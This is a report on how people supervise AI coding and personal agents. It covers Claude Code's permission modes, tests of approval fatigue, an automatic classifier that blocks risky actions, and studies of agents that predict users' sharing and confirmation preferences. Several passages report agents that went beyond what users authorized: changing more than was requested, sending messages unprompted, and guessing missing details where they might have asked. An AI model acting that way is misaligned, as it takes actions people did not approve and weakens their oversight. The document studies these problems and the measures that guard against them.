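Those experiments used staged bookings, messages and mistakes, so participants had little to lose by clicking "Proceed". People who use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, work on their own files, and Anthropic has published records of when they approve, refuse and interrupt the agent. The records cover far more people than any of the experiments, but Anthropic was measuring its own product.

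### What each permission mode asks

A permission mode sets which actions Claude Code takes without asking. In Manual mode, the agent stops before most edits, commands and network requests and shows the user what it is about to do. The user can approve or refuse, tell it not to ask again about that kind of command, or switch to another mode. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes.

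| Mode | What runs without asking | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | A prompt before most other actions |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing and common file commands, such as moving and copying | Prompts for other commands, and edits to review afterwards |
| Plan | Reading, and commands that pass an automatic check | A written plan to approve or send back before any editing starts |
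| Auto | Everything that passes an automatic check | Few prompts, and a notice when the check blocks something |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance | No prompts, because Claude Code refuses everything else |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A warning on first use, then almost no prompts |

Users can also write their own rules. An allow rule lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode. Two people in the same mode may therefore see very different numbers of prompts.

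### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users by how many sessions they had completed. At the time, Claude Code still started everyone in Manual mode. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of them, and at 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

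Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently. Someone who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run can watch and step in when it goes wrong. Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), and 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When the agent stopped to consult the user, it was most often to offer a choice of approaches (35%), and only 11% of these stops were to get approval or confirmation.

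These averages can't show whether individuals change. Suppose 100 people start using the agent, and 20 always auto-approve while 80 never do. By the 750th session, 16 of the 20 are still using it, but only 24 of the 80 are. Auto-approvers now make up 40% of the remaining users, although nobody has changed. The figure would also be 40% if all 100 people stayed and 20 of the 80 switched to auto-approving. In the first case, an agent could learn on the first day what someone wants and rely on it, but in the second it would have to keep checking whether that had changed.

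Users leaving probably doesn't fully explain the rise in interruptions. If auto-approvers and other users each interrupted at a constant rate, and all sessions had the same number of turns, auto-approvers would have to interrupt 21% of turns and everyone else 1% for the average to rise from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

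The most experienced users are also unusually active. The comparison covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Anthropic could redraw the curves using only the accounts that reached 750 sessions. Any remaining rise would reflect changes in those users' behaviour, though better models and new features could have caused them.

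Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measured delegation by the number of actions the agent took per instruction. A model read about 400,000 sessions and rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. The agent took about five actions per instruction from novices and about 12 from experts. The gap is smaller after adjusting for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the agent's model. Each step on the five-point expertise scale then adds about 9%, or roughly 40% from novice to expert. The ratings are specific to the task, so an experienced engineer starting on an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, fewer than two each on average, so this study can't follow individuals either.

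### How much users differ

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern routine commands, which a careful reader would approve too. The button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many rejections are requests for a revision. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans, but it does suggest that users have more to contribute when an agent asks about its overall approach than about a single command.

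Users' settings also varied. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. Almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very permissive one if those are shares of all active users, but only about half did if they are shares of rule-writers. At some point, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

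People chose different settings, but these figures don't show how much their preferences differed. The quarter of sessions that began in bypass mode could come from a quarter of users, or from a tenth who start many sessions. The 97% approval rate could mean that everyone refuses three prompts in a hundred, or that nine users in ten approve everything while the other one refuses 30%. Some people who bypass prompts work on an isolated test machine, where mistakes do little damage, and might want to be asked elsewhere.

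An independent survey gives a better idea of how much people differ. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked 203 developers how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities, such as testing and planning. About four-fifths of the developers used Claude Code, and most used other agents too. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. An agent that decided when to ask based only on the type of work would therefore miss most of the differences between these users.

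Some of the remaining 70.3% is noise in the answers, and some must come from people like Hanna in the invented table, who wants to be asked about one kind of task and not another. Each developer rated each activity only once, so Wu and colleagues can't separate the two. Past trouble with agents also seems to matter. Of the developers who had interrupted an agent for changing more than they requested, 59% wanted it to check in whenever it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others.

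### Approval fatigue

A high approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish users with approval fatigue from users who have decided not to be asked, because both click approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* also surveyed software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time.

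To measure attention, a researcher has to include a request that the user should refuse. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

The testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that it had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so human approval added almost nothing to the automatic check.

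Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous commands appeared at random moments. If they didn't, the people who reached 50 prompts may have been approving prompts quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have taken less care because the code wasn't theirs.

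Some prompts don't tell even a careful reader enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had auto-approved the action. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the test can't show how people differ. One tester in seven might read every prompt, or they might all read about one prompt in seven. An agent should find the careful people and ask them in the first case, but asking anyone does little good in the second.

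People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 participants, none of whom worked in software. One group of 34 had to allow or deny all 18 actions that an assistant proposed during a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The group blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. They saw few prompts, each describing an action in plain language. Some of the actions they allowed beyond the task may have been useful to them rather than mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

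### When asking stops being worthwhile

Careless approval weakens the case for asking. In the terms used for LookOut, if the user wants an action with probability p and catches only a share q of unwanted actions (r in the earlier formula), asking beats acting only if

**c < q(1 − p)L**

In the LookOut example, a wrong action lost 20 units, and a question burdened user A by 1 unit and user B by 4. If the agent is right 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and the user catches every error, asking prevents an expected loss of 2 units, so the agent should ask A but not B. If the user catches only 13.6% of errors (q = 0.136), asking prevents 0.136 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.27 units, which is less than 1, so the agent shouldn't ask even A.

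The table uses the same stakes and compares asking with both acting and doing nothing.

| Share of unwanted actions caught | Expected loss prevented by asking at p = 0.9 | When to ask user A | When to ask user B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (LookOut's assumption) | 2.00 | p from 0.10 to 0.95 | p from 0.40 to 0.80 |
| 59.6% (Yan) | 1.19 | p from 0.50 to 0.92 | never |
| 17% (Anthropic's testers, early in a session) | 0.34 | p from 0.66 to 0.71 | never |
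| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers, overall) | 0.27 | never | never |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts) | 0.10 | never | never |

Although A and B have the same stakes, the right number of confirmation requests for A depends heavily on how well A reads them. An agent can't tell from ordinary approvals how well a user reads, because users approve safe requests whether or not they read them. It would have to see how the user responds to requests that should be refused, which are rare.

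The number of requests also affects q. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads each one with a reviewer who gets three hundred and is likely to approve a harmful action among the harmless ones. Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. Ideally, it would ask only about the actions where a refusal matters most.

But when the user is unlikely to notice a disastrous request, the agent is better off refusing to take the action than asking about it. Suppose a wrong action would lose 1,000 units instead of 20, while the benefit of a right action stays at 10, p at 0.9 and q at 0.136. For user A, acting is worth 9 − 100 = −91, asking is worth 9 − 86.4 − 1 = −78.4, and doing nothing is worth 0.

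An automatic check that catches 89% of unwanted actions prevents 1.78 of the 2 units of expected loss in the original example, without interrupting anyone. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an early version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's own staff, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. Anthropic concluded that the check was a big improvement for people who had been skipping permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully.

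### Automatic review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions in auto mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October it began extending this default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an outside guide, also reports this. Sessions that run without a user present still start in Manual mode, as do those of organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

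People who had already chosen another starting mode keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Anyone else can change modes with a keystroke or choose a different default in the settings. Administrators can turn off auto mode for a whole organization.

In auto mode, reading files and editing the current project usually need no review. A separate AI model checks most other actions and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic's documentation lists dozens of things that it blocks by default, including:

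- sending sensitive data outside the organization
- releasing software to the public, or changing a live database's structure
- deleting large amounts of cloud storage
- overwriting a project's shared history
- merging a code change that no person has approved

The agent then usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

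A user can lift many of these blocks by telling the agent exactly what it may do. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't let it overwrite shared history, because it doesn't name the branch. Anthropic designed the check never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user agrees, so the user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This block resembles the refusal the formula gave when L was 1,000.

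People who want more confirmation requests can stay in auto mode and add ask rules, such as one that applies to every upload to a shared project. They can also say "wait until I review before deploying", and the check will block matching actions. A typed instruction is less reliable than a rule, because Claude Code may lose it when it shortens a long conversation.

Auto mode also nudges the agent to carry on without asking clarifying questions, though people who want no approval requests may still want them. Someone like Owen, who wants no approval requests but every question up front, has to tell the agent to ask.

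Besides the test with 1,053 people, Anthropic cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged and an AI model had graded for harm. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in its agent running longer without interruption. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

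The new default makes later usage records hard to compare with earlier ones. In February, new users had to change a setting to auto-approve, but now they start with automatic review by default. A jump in auto-approval after August would therefore be weak evidence of what people want.

Other companies offer similar arrangements. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic review mode and a full-access mode, and GitHub's coding agent can upload changes to its own branch of a project but not directly to the main one. Wu and colleagues surveyed users of several such products and found that 64% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was 61% even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. This link remained after Wu and colleagues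 accounted for how much people used agents.

Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI also let users choose between approving an action once and approving similar actions for the rest of a session or longer. *Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeatedly clicking "allow" should not by itself count as evidence that someone wants the agent to make that decision without asking. Some interviewees clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or had a deadline. An agent that treated those clicks as a preference would ask them less often, even when they had time to read the prompts.

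## Predicting which data one person lets an agent share

If hurried clicks are poor evidence of what someone wants, an agent could instead collect a few deliberate answers and predict the rest. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried this for one kind of action, passing the user's personal data to tools such as a booking site or a tax program. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who surveyed developers.) They asked 205 people in the United States what they would let an agent share, then built a system to predict the answers.

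### What the participants decided

Participants imagined training a personal assistant. The researchers first asked about their attitudes to privacy, hoping to make them as careful as they would be in real life. Each person then answered 20 permission questions, drawn from eight areas of life and 21 tools, such as whether the agent could give a tax program the user's Social Security number. In five of the 20 questions, the agent also asked for data that the task didn't need, and every question included a warning that this could happen.

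For each piece of data there were four possible answers:

- Yes, always share.
- Yes, but ask me next time.
- No, but ask me next time.
- No, never share.

Answering "always" or "never" hands later decisions to the agent. When the task needed the data, 82.8% of participants chose "always" at least once and 68.0% chose "never" at least once, so most people were willing to delegate something. (The paper also gives 95.1% for "always", apparently counting every request.) But on average they answered "always" to 33.8% of the requests for needed data and "never" to 10.7%, so they wanted the agent to ask again about 55% of the time.

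Wu and colleagues compared participants' answers with their own list of the data each task needed. Overall, participants shared unnecessary data much more often than they withheld necessary data. About 97% shared something unnecessary at least once, and nine in ten did so in at least 15.4% of requests. About 91% withheld something necessary at least once. Only 18.7% matched the list for at least 90% of the data, and nobody matched it completely.

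Some of these mismatches are deliberate. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time, and a parent may understand that a tool needs the name and still refuse to share it. Sharing data that a task doesn't need looks more like a misunderstanding. Participants shared the name of their online workspace unnecessarily in 88.9% of cases, probably because they couldn't tell whether the tool needed it.

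### What influenced their answers

The subject of the request made a large difference.

| Area | "Always share" | "Never share" | "Ask me next time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |

Answers also varied within an area. For travel, participants chose "always" 43.9% of the time for their calendar but only 17.8% for their cloud storage, where the agent was fetching things like passport scans. A single rule for all travel data would be too broad for many people.

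Participants shared unnecessary data about 38% of the time when they recognized that the task didn't need it, and about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it did. Participants under 25 chose "always" more often than those over 55 (35.0% versus 25.5%). People who were more familiar with AI tools also chose it more often than those who were less familiar. Men and women gave similar answers.

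When the agent requested unnecessary data, the share of people who chose "never" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%, and the share who chose "always" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent's mistakes make people more cautious, but some of the change comes from people correctly refusing to share data the task didn't need.

### How the predictor combines one person's answers with other people's

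The predictor works in four steps:

1. A language model reads a short description of the person, including age range, education, gender, use of AI and attitude to privacy. It also reads the person's earlier decisions, each with the task, the tool, the data and the answer.
2. Separately, a method called collaborative filtering, common in film recommendations, looks for people who answered alike. It starts from a table with a row for each person and a column for each kind of request, in which most cells are empty. It represents every person and every request as a list of numbers, and repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours, so people who gave similar answers end up with similar lists. Multiplying a person's list by a request's list, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score. A high score predicts "share".
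3. The system keeps only the collaborative predictions it is most confident about, which cover 35% of requests, and adds them to the language model's instructions as examples. Adding all of them made the results worse.
4. The language model predicts "share" or "don't share" for the new request and states how confident it is.

Suppose Owen has answered questions about his calendar and his flights, but none about his hotel bookings. If people who answered like him let the agent share their hotel details, the language model treats that as a likely answer for Owen too.

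Wu and colleagues tested the predictor on answers it hadn't seen from the same people, and it predicted 85.1% of them correctly. The language model alone, using only the person's own answers, got 84.4%, and collaborative filtering alone got 83.3%. Adding other people's answers therefore raised accuracy by only 0.7 points, but it also reduced how often the system shared something the person would have refused, from 17.9% of such cases to 15.2%.

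The person's own answers made a much bigger difference. Wu and colleagues report the following results for the combined system:

| Earlier tasks the person had answered questions about | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% |

The first one to four tasks raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, or about 16% of the starting figure. One task can involve several pieces of data, so these tasks probably require about eight separate answers, which is a small burden for a new user.

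Of the 7,563 answers in the test, 5,244 were "always share", so a system that always predicted that answer would have been right 69.3% of the time. The system tested did slightly worse than that when it knew someone's age, education and attitude to privacy but none of their answers. Some of the early gain may come from learning that people in this study usually say yes, but not all of it, because the system also got better at spotting refusals.

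### What 85% means for 100 requests

The error rates show what would happen to 100 requests with the test's mix of answers, of which the person would allow about 69 and refuse about 31.

| System | Right | Wrongly refused | Wrongly shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Predictor, no earlier answers | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Predictor, 1–4 earlier tasks | 78 | 14 | 8 |
| Predictor, all earlier answers | 85 | 10 | 5 |

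With all the earlier answers, the predictor makes 15 mistakes. In ten of them, it withholds something the person would have shared, so a booking may fail or the person may have to step in. In the other five, it shares something the person wanted to keep private, which the agent usually can't undo. These five may matter more than the other ten, but the 85% accuracy figure counts them all equally.

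The predictor can also decide only when it is confident and leave the other requests to the user. At a strict setting, it decided 25.9% of requests, got 94.4% of those right, and left 74.1% undecided. That amounts to one or two wrong decisions per 100 requests.

When the full predictor's answer is "share", it is wrong 7.2% of the time. By the LookOut formula, it is therefore worth asking a careful user first if the harm of wrongly sharing the data is more than about 14 times the burden of the question. This would nearly always be true of bank details but rarely of a list of favourite films.

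*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for an earlier decision that settles the new one, so users can check why it did or didn't ask. If someone let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account, the system infers that the bank may have part of the number for the same purpose. If they shared only part of it, that doesn't settle whether the bank may have the full number, so the system asks. The system made up to 40.6% fewer errors in recognizing requests the user would approve than a language model that simply read the past decisions.

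Wu and colleagues trained and tested their predictor only on "always" and "never" answers, so all of its accuracy figures exclude "ask me next time", the answer that matters most for confirmation requests. They also dropped people who had given firm answers in fewer than five tasks, which left 181 participants. The people who most want to be asked are therefore the most likely to be missing. The predictor estimates whether someone would agree to share data, but not whether they would want to be asked.

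### How much people really differ

Wu and colleagues found that people were fairly consistent in what they let an agent share. In entertainment and smart-home tasks, about 85% of participants allowed everything or refused everything. In shopping, finance and travel, 32% to 44% did. Nearly half (46.3%) allowed sharing at similar rates in all the areas they answered about.

Participants' preferences also resembled one another. When two participants had answered the same requests, their preferences overlapped by at least 60% in 69.7% of pairs. This weakens the claim that everyone needs a different policy, but much of the similarity may come from most people saying yes to most requests rather than from shared tastes. Participants said yes to roughly four requests in five, counting "yes, but ask me next time". If two people each said yes to a random 80% of requests, on average both would share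 64% of the data and at least one would share 96%, so their overlap would be 64/96, or about 67%.

People agreed about sharing music history and hobbies, and disagreed most about the data that can do the most damage, such as passwords, driving licences and payment details. They split almost evenly on account credentials. The predictor was also least accurate on these kinds of data. It was right every time about hobbies and fitness goals, but only 59.1% of the time about payment methods, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed.

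Its accuracy also varied between people, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of participants it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. The predictor got only 49.0% of one person's answers right. That person shared freely for travel, health and smart-home tasks but mostly refused for social, finance and shopping tasks. Like Hanna in the invented table, they were consistent within each kind of task, but the system kept applying what it had learned in one area to another.

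Wu and colleagues didn't test a system that gives everyone the most common answer to each request, a comparison that would have shown how much personalization adds. A study of phone permissions comes closer to measuring this. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, asked 307 people to describe their privacy preferences in their own words and then decide whether apps could use their camera, location and so on. More than 75% of people agreed in only four of 15 situations where the answer was a matter of taste. GPT-4o matched 66.5% of people's decisions without the descriptions and 70.4% with them. The effect on individuals varied much more, from a gain of 55 points to a loss of 33. Some of the people with the largest losses had described themselves as cautious and then allowed nearly everything, or the reverse.

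When the personalized model and a user disagreed, the researchers showed the user the model's choice and reasons, and the user accepted that choice 49% of the time. Users accepted it 60% of the time when they had allowed sharing and the model had refused, but 27% of the time when they had refused and the model had allowed it. They may have noticed something they had missed, or the model's reasons may just have persuaded them. Either way, a person's first answer is an imperfect guide to what they want on reflection, and the 85% figure from Wu and colleagues measures agreement with first answers.

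### The same problem on phones

Years before, phone researchers had tried both ideas, learning from similar people and learning from one's own earlier answers. Android offered more than 130 permissions, and *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones* (Liu, Lin and Sadeh) reported that expecting users to review them all had proved unrealistic. It examined whether a few "privacy profiles", each a set of preferences typical of one group of users, could help. *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2014) also grouped users this way and found that the groups captured their diverse preferences well. *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 2016) then presented an assistant that recommended settings. Users adopted 79% of its recommendations, according to Schaffhauser's *Assistance, Please! Smartphone Users Prefer Help with Privacy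 Settings* (2016). That is encouraging, but the figure may partly reflect people's tendency to accept whatever a screen suggests.

From version 6.0, Android took a simpler approach. It asked the user the first time an app requested a sensitive permission, and applied the answer to every later request by that app for the same permission. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) compared the remembered answers with what people wanted when later requests came. For the median user, the phone wrongly allowed 6.6% of requests and wrongly refused 5.0%.

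That is about 12 mistakes in 100 requests, compared with 15 for Wu and colleagues' predictor. The comparison favors the phone, because apps repeat the same few requests while an agent constantly meets new tasks and new kinds of data. Still, it suggests that an agent could start simply, by reusing the person's earlier answer when a request matches exactly and predicting only for requests it hasn't seen before.

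### Does this carry over to other actions?

People's choices about sharing data may be easier to predict than their choices about sending, spending or deleting. Besides the group that approved every action, Yan's experiment included 35 people who chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of four kinds of action before the simulated day began.

| Kind of action | Chose "allow" or "never" | Chose "ask" |
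|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 4 | 31 |
| Sending or publishing | 4 | 31 |
| Deleting | 6 | 29 |
| Reading private information | 12 | 23 |

People were most willing to set a firm rule in advance for private information, and most who did chose "never". Almost nobody set one for spending or sending, so a predictor that learns only from firm rules would have very little data on those. But the categories were broad, so a single rule had to cover all spending, and people might have been firmer about a $5 limit.

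Their answers were also less consistent than in Wu and colleagues' study. Before the simulated day, Yan asked each person about two examples of every kind of action. In 66 of 140 cases, the person answered the two differently. Later, the assistant asked for approval of 56 unrequested actions that people had said it should never take, and they approved 24. A predictor trained only on the earlier answers would have refused those 24 as well.

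People may want to be asked before an agent does something irreversible, even if it has correctly predicted that they want it done. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent for everyday tasks. One had told the agent to send an email as soon as it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. On average, the students rated their wish to approve important actions at 4.60 out of 5. The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

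*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes extending prediction to agents' actions in general. A small model would learn from a user's past approvals and refusals, apply them to similar actions and gradually give older decisions less weight. Nobody has yet tested this proposal, and the model would learn from everyday approvals, many of which people give out of habit. It would also need to predict whether the user wants to be asked, which Wu and colleagues' system doesn't do. For example, Ruth would approve nearly every email her agent drafts to a client, but she would still want to see each one.

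## Agents that try to learn how often a user wants to be asked

Ruth's agent can't learn from her approvals that she wants to see each email, but it might learn this from her reactions. If it sends a message on its own and she objects, it could remember that and ask next time. Several research groups have tested whether agents can learn this way. Most of their tests use simulated users, which are AI models that play people with particular preferences, so the researchers know what each user wants and can test different agents on the same tasks.

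### Learning from one earlier conversation

In *PrefIx*, published in February 2026, Li and colleagues gave each simulated user one of 31 preferences and told it never to state that preference outright. A user who wanted no confirmation requests might tell the agent to run the whole job without stopping, and become impatient if it paused. A user who wanted to confirm every action might interrupt to say so.

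Agents usually ask for approval in ordinary prose, which makes the requests hard to count. In PrefIx, a confirmation request is a tool call, recorded in the same way as a command to move a file. The researchers could therefore compare what the agent did with the sequence the user's preference called for, which might include a request for every action, one for each group of related actions, or none.

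Four models did the tasks under two conditions. In one, they had only general instructions. In the other, they also had an earlier conversation with the user and had to work out the user's preference from it. AI judges then rated the user's experience and how well the agent matched that preference, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Gain in rated experience | Gain in fit with the preference |
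|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.6% | 32.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.8% | 16.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Average | 7.6% | 18.5% |

The average rating for fit rose from 3.28 to 3.88, so even the agents that adapted often missed what the user wanted. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest experience rating before adapting and still gained the most. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that stronger models gained less because they had less room to improve.

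Some of the gain may not come from learning about the user. Both sets of instructions told the agents to avoid unnecessary interruptions, but only the adapting agents' instructions warned that needless messages and requests would be penalized. That warning alone could have made the agents less annoying to any user.

The judges were the same four models that took the test, which could have biased the ratings. As a check, five volunteers rated 20 of the conversations, and their ratings of fit agreed fairly well with the judges' (a rank correlation of 0.75). The test had only about nine tasks for each preference, so it provides little evidence about confirmation alone. Each user also had only one preference, which never changed.

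### Four months with the same user

MemPABench, the test environment in *Why Bother Me Again?*, follows users for much longer. Li and colleagues, who released it in October 2026, treat a preference as a value that depends on the user, the context, the attribute and the time. MemPABench has two contexts, work and personal life, and 14 attributes, so each user has 28 preferences at any moment. One of them is how much the agent may do without approval at work.

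That attribute has three settings, reactive, self-directed and autonomous, which produced 24, eight and no requests respectively in the meeting example. In one session, a user who prefers the self-directed setting asks the agent to put Thursday art classes in the calendar and email the studio to enrol. The agent should add the classes to the calendar without asking, but ask before it sends the email. A reactive agent would ask about both, and an autonomous one would do both and report back.

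Each of the four simulated users has 99 sessions, spread over four simulated months. The agent can use 83 tools for tasks such as email, shopping and room bookings, and the effects of its actions carry over into later sessions. Each session leads up to a decision about one preference. The agent must name the setting it chooses, and separate software then applies it, for example by holding an email until the user approves.

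The users react to what the agent does but never name a setting. When the agent texts someone without asking, a user who wants to approve outgoing messages at work replies that "anything going out to someone else needs to be run past me first." A useful memory system would store that sentence and retrieve it the next time the agent is about to send something.

In five of the 99 sessions, a scripted event changes one of the user's preferences. In one of these five, the agent deals with three personal errands in a single reply, and a cheap overnight flight goes unbooked. The user then tells it to work on one item at a time.

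After the last session, the researchers tested every preference three times. The agent could use its memory but not transcripts of past sessions. They also tested the changing preferences just before each change.

Li and colleagues distinguish three stages at which the agent can fail:

- **Acquiring.** The agent doesn't store anything useful about the preference, such as the complaint about Carla's text.
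- **Selecting.** The agent reaches a similar decision and picks the wrong setting, either because it doesn't find the stored complaint or because it ignores it.
- **Carrying out.** The agent picks the right setting but doesn't behave accordingly.

### What the agents remembered

The researchers tried four models with four kinds of memory. In the simplest kind, file memory, a model summarizes older conversations in a document, and the agent reads the whole document each time. The other three store messages or notes and search them for text similar to the user's latest message. For comparison, some agents had no memory, and others received the correct setting before each test.

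| | Right setting | Right both at work and at home, where the two differ | Right both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 21.8% | 11.2% |
| Search-based memories | 49.9–50.0% | 19.9–22.2% | 10.8–15.0% |
| File memory | 59.2% | 14.4% | 25.4% |
| Agent told the setting | 99.0% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

An agent that picked settings at random would be right 45.2% of the time. After four months of sessions, the best agents scored about 14 percentage points higher than that. The search-based agents scored about 5 points higher, no better than an agent with no memory.

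The last two columns require two correct answers. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time for attributes with two settings and a ninth of the time for those with three. File memory's 25.4% for changes is therefore about what random guessing would score if every attribute had two settings. Agents without memory did worse because they tended to make the same choice every time, which can't be right both before and after a change.

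The search-based memories mostly failed to select relevant preferences, even though they had often stored them. In a sample of what agents saw just before choosing, file memory supplied a relevant preference in 60 of 111 cases, while the three search-based memories together did so in 7 of 334. For example, one user had objected to a reminder that the agent sent unprompted, and all four memories stored the objection. When the agent next had to decide whether to contact this user, one search-based memory returned the old reminder without the objection, and the other two returned unrelated events. With all three, the agent wrongly chose to contact the user.

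This is probably because the search looks for similar subjects. A request to book a room resembles earlier messages about rooms, but not a complaint about how the agent behaved. An agent could store such complaints separately and read them before every decision, which is close to what file memory does.

Agents that had been told the setting selected it almost every time, so an agent could avoid most of these failures by asking users directly. For approvals, it would need to ask two questions, one about work and one about personal life, and another whenever something goes wrong. People don't always know in advance what they will want, so the agent would still have to watch for objections.

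### Why choices about asking are harder than choices about style

Some of the 14 attributes change only how a reply reads, such as its length or tone. Others change what the agent does, including whether it asks before acting, whether it contacts the user unprompted and how it deals with missing information.

| | Choices about replies | Choices about actions |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 56.6% right | 40.3% right |
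| File memory | 62.9% right | 54.3% right |

Agents without memory did worse on choices about actions than random guessing, which would be right 44.4% of the time. They had strong defaults that didn't suit these users. Li and colleagues argue that developers shape a model's default behaviour to complete tasks and to suit an average user. The agent therefore needs good evidence about a particular person before it departs from those defaults.

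Without memory, two of the four models most often chose the autonomous approval setting. The other two most often chose the self-directed setting, one of them all 36 times. None usually chose the reactive setting, so Ruth would have had to correct any of them. When information was missing, three of the four most often guessed instead of asking.

File memory raised accuracy by 14 points for actions and about 6 points for replies, so choices about asking are harder at the start, but an agent can learn more about them. General ability didn't help much. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest general intelligence index score of the three models with a listed score, but it selected the fewest correct settings.

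Selection accuracy also gives all mistakes equal weight, as the permission predictor's accuracy figure did. Sending a client an email before Ruth has seen it counts the same as needlessly asking Owen for confirmation.

Even agents that were told the user's preference struggled to follow it for five settings, including two about clarifying questions. In one case, an agent correctly chose the setting for a user who wanted to be asked for each missing detail separately. It then decided that nothing was missing and made a calendar entry for a visit to a framing shop, with an arrival time it had worked out itself. The user replied that it should have asked.

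None of the three approval settings was among the five. One likely reason is that the software held back the email whatever the model wrote. A product could do the same, so that the model would only have to choose the right setting and couldn't break it by accident. But software like this can't make a model notice that it is missing a fact.

### A preference that spilled from home to work

User B, who lost the cheap flight, wanted the agent to handle personal errands one at a time and check before starting the next. At work, User B still wanted it to deal with several topics together in one organized reply.

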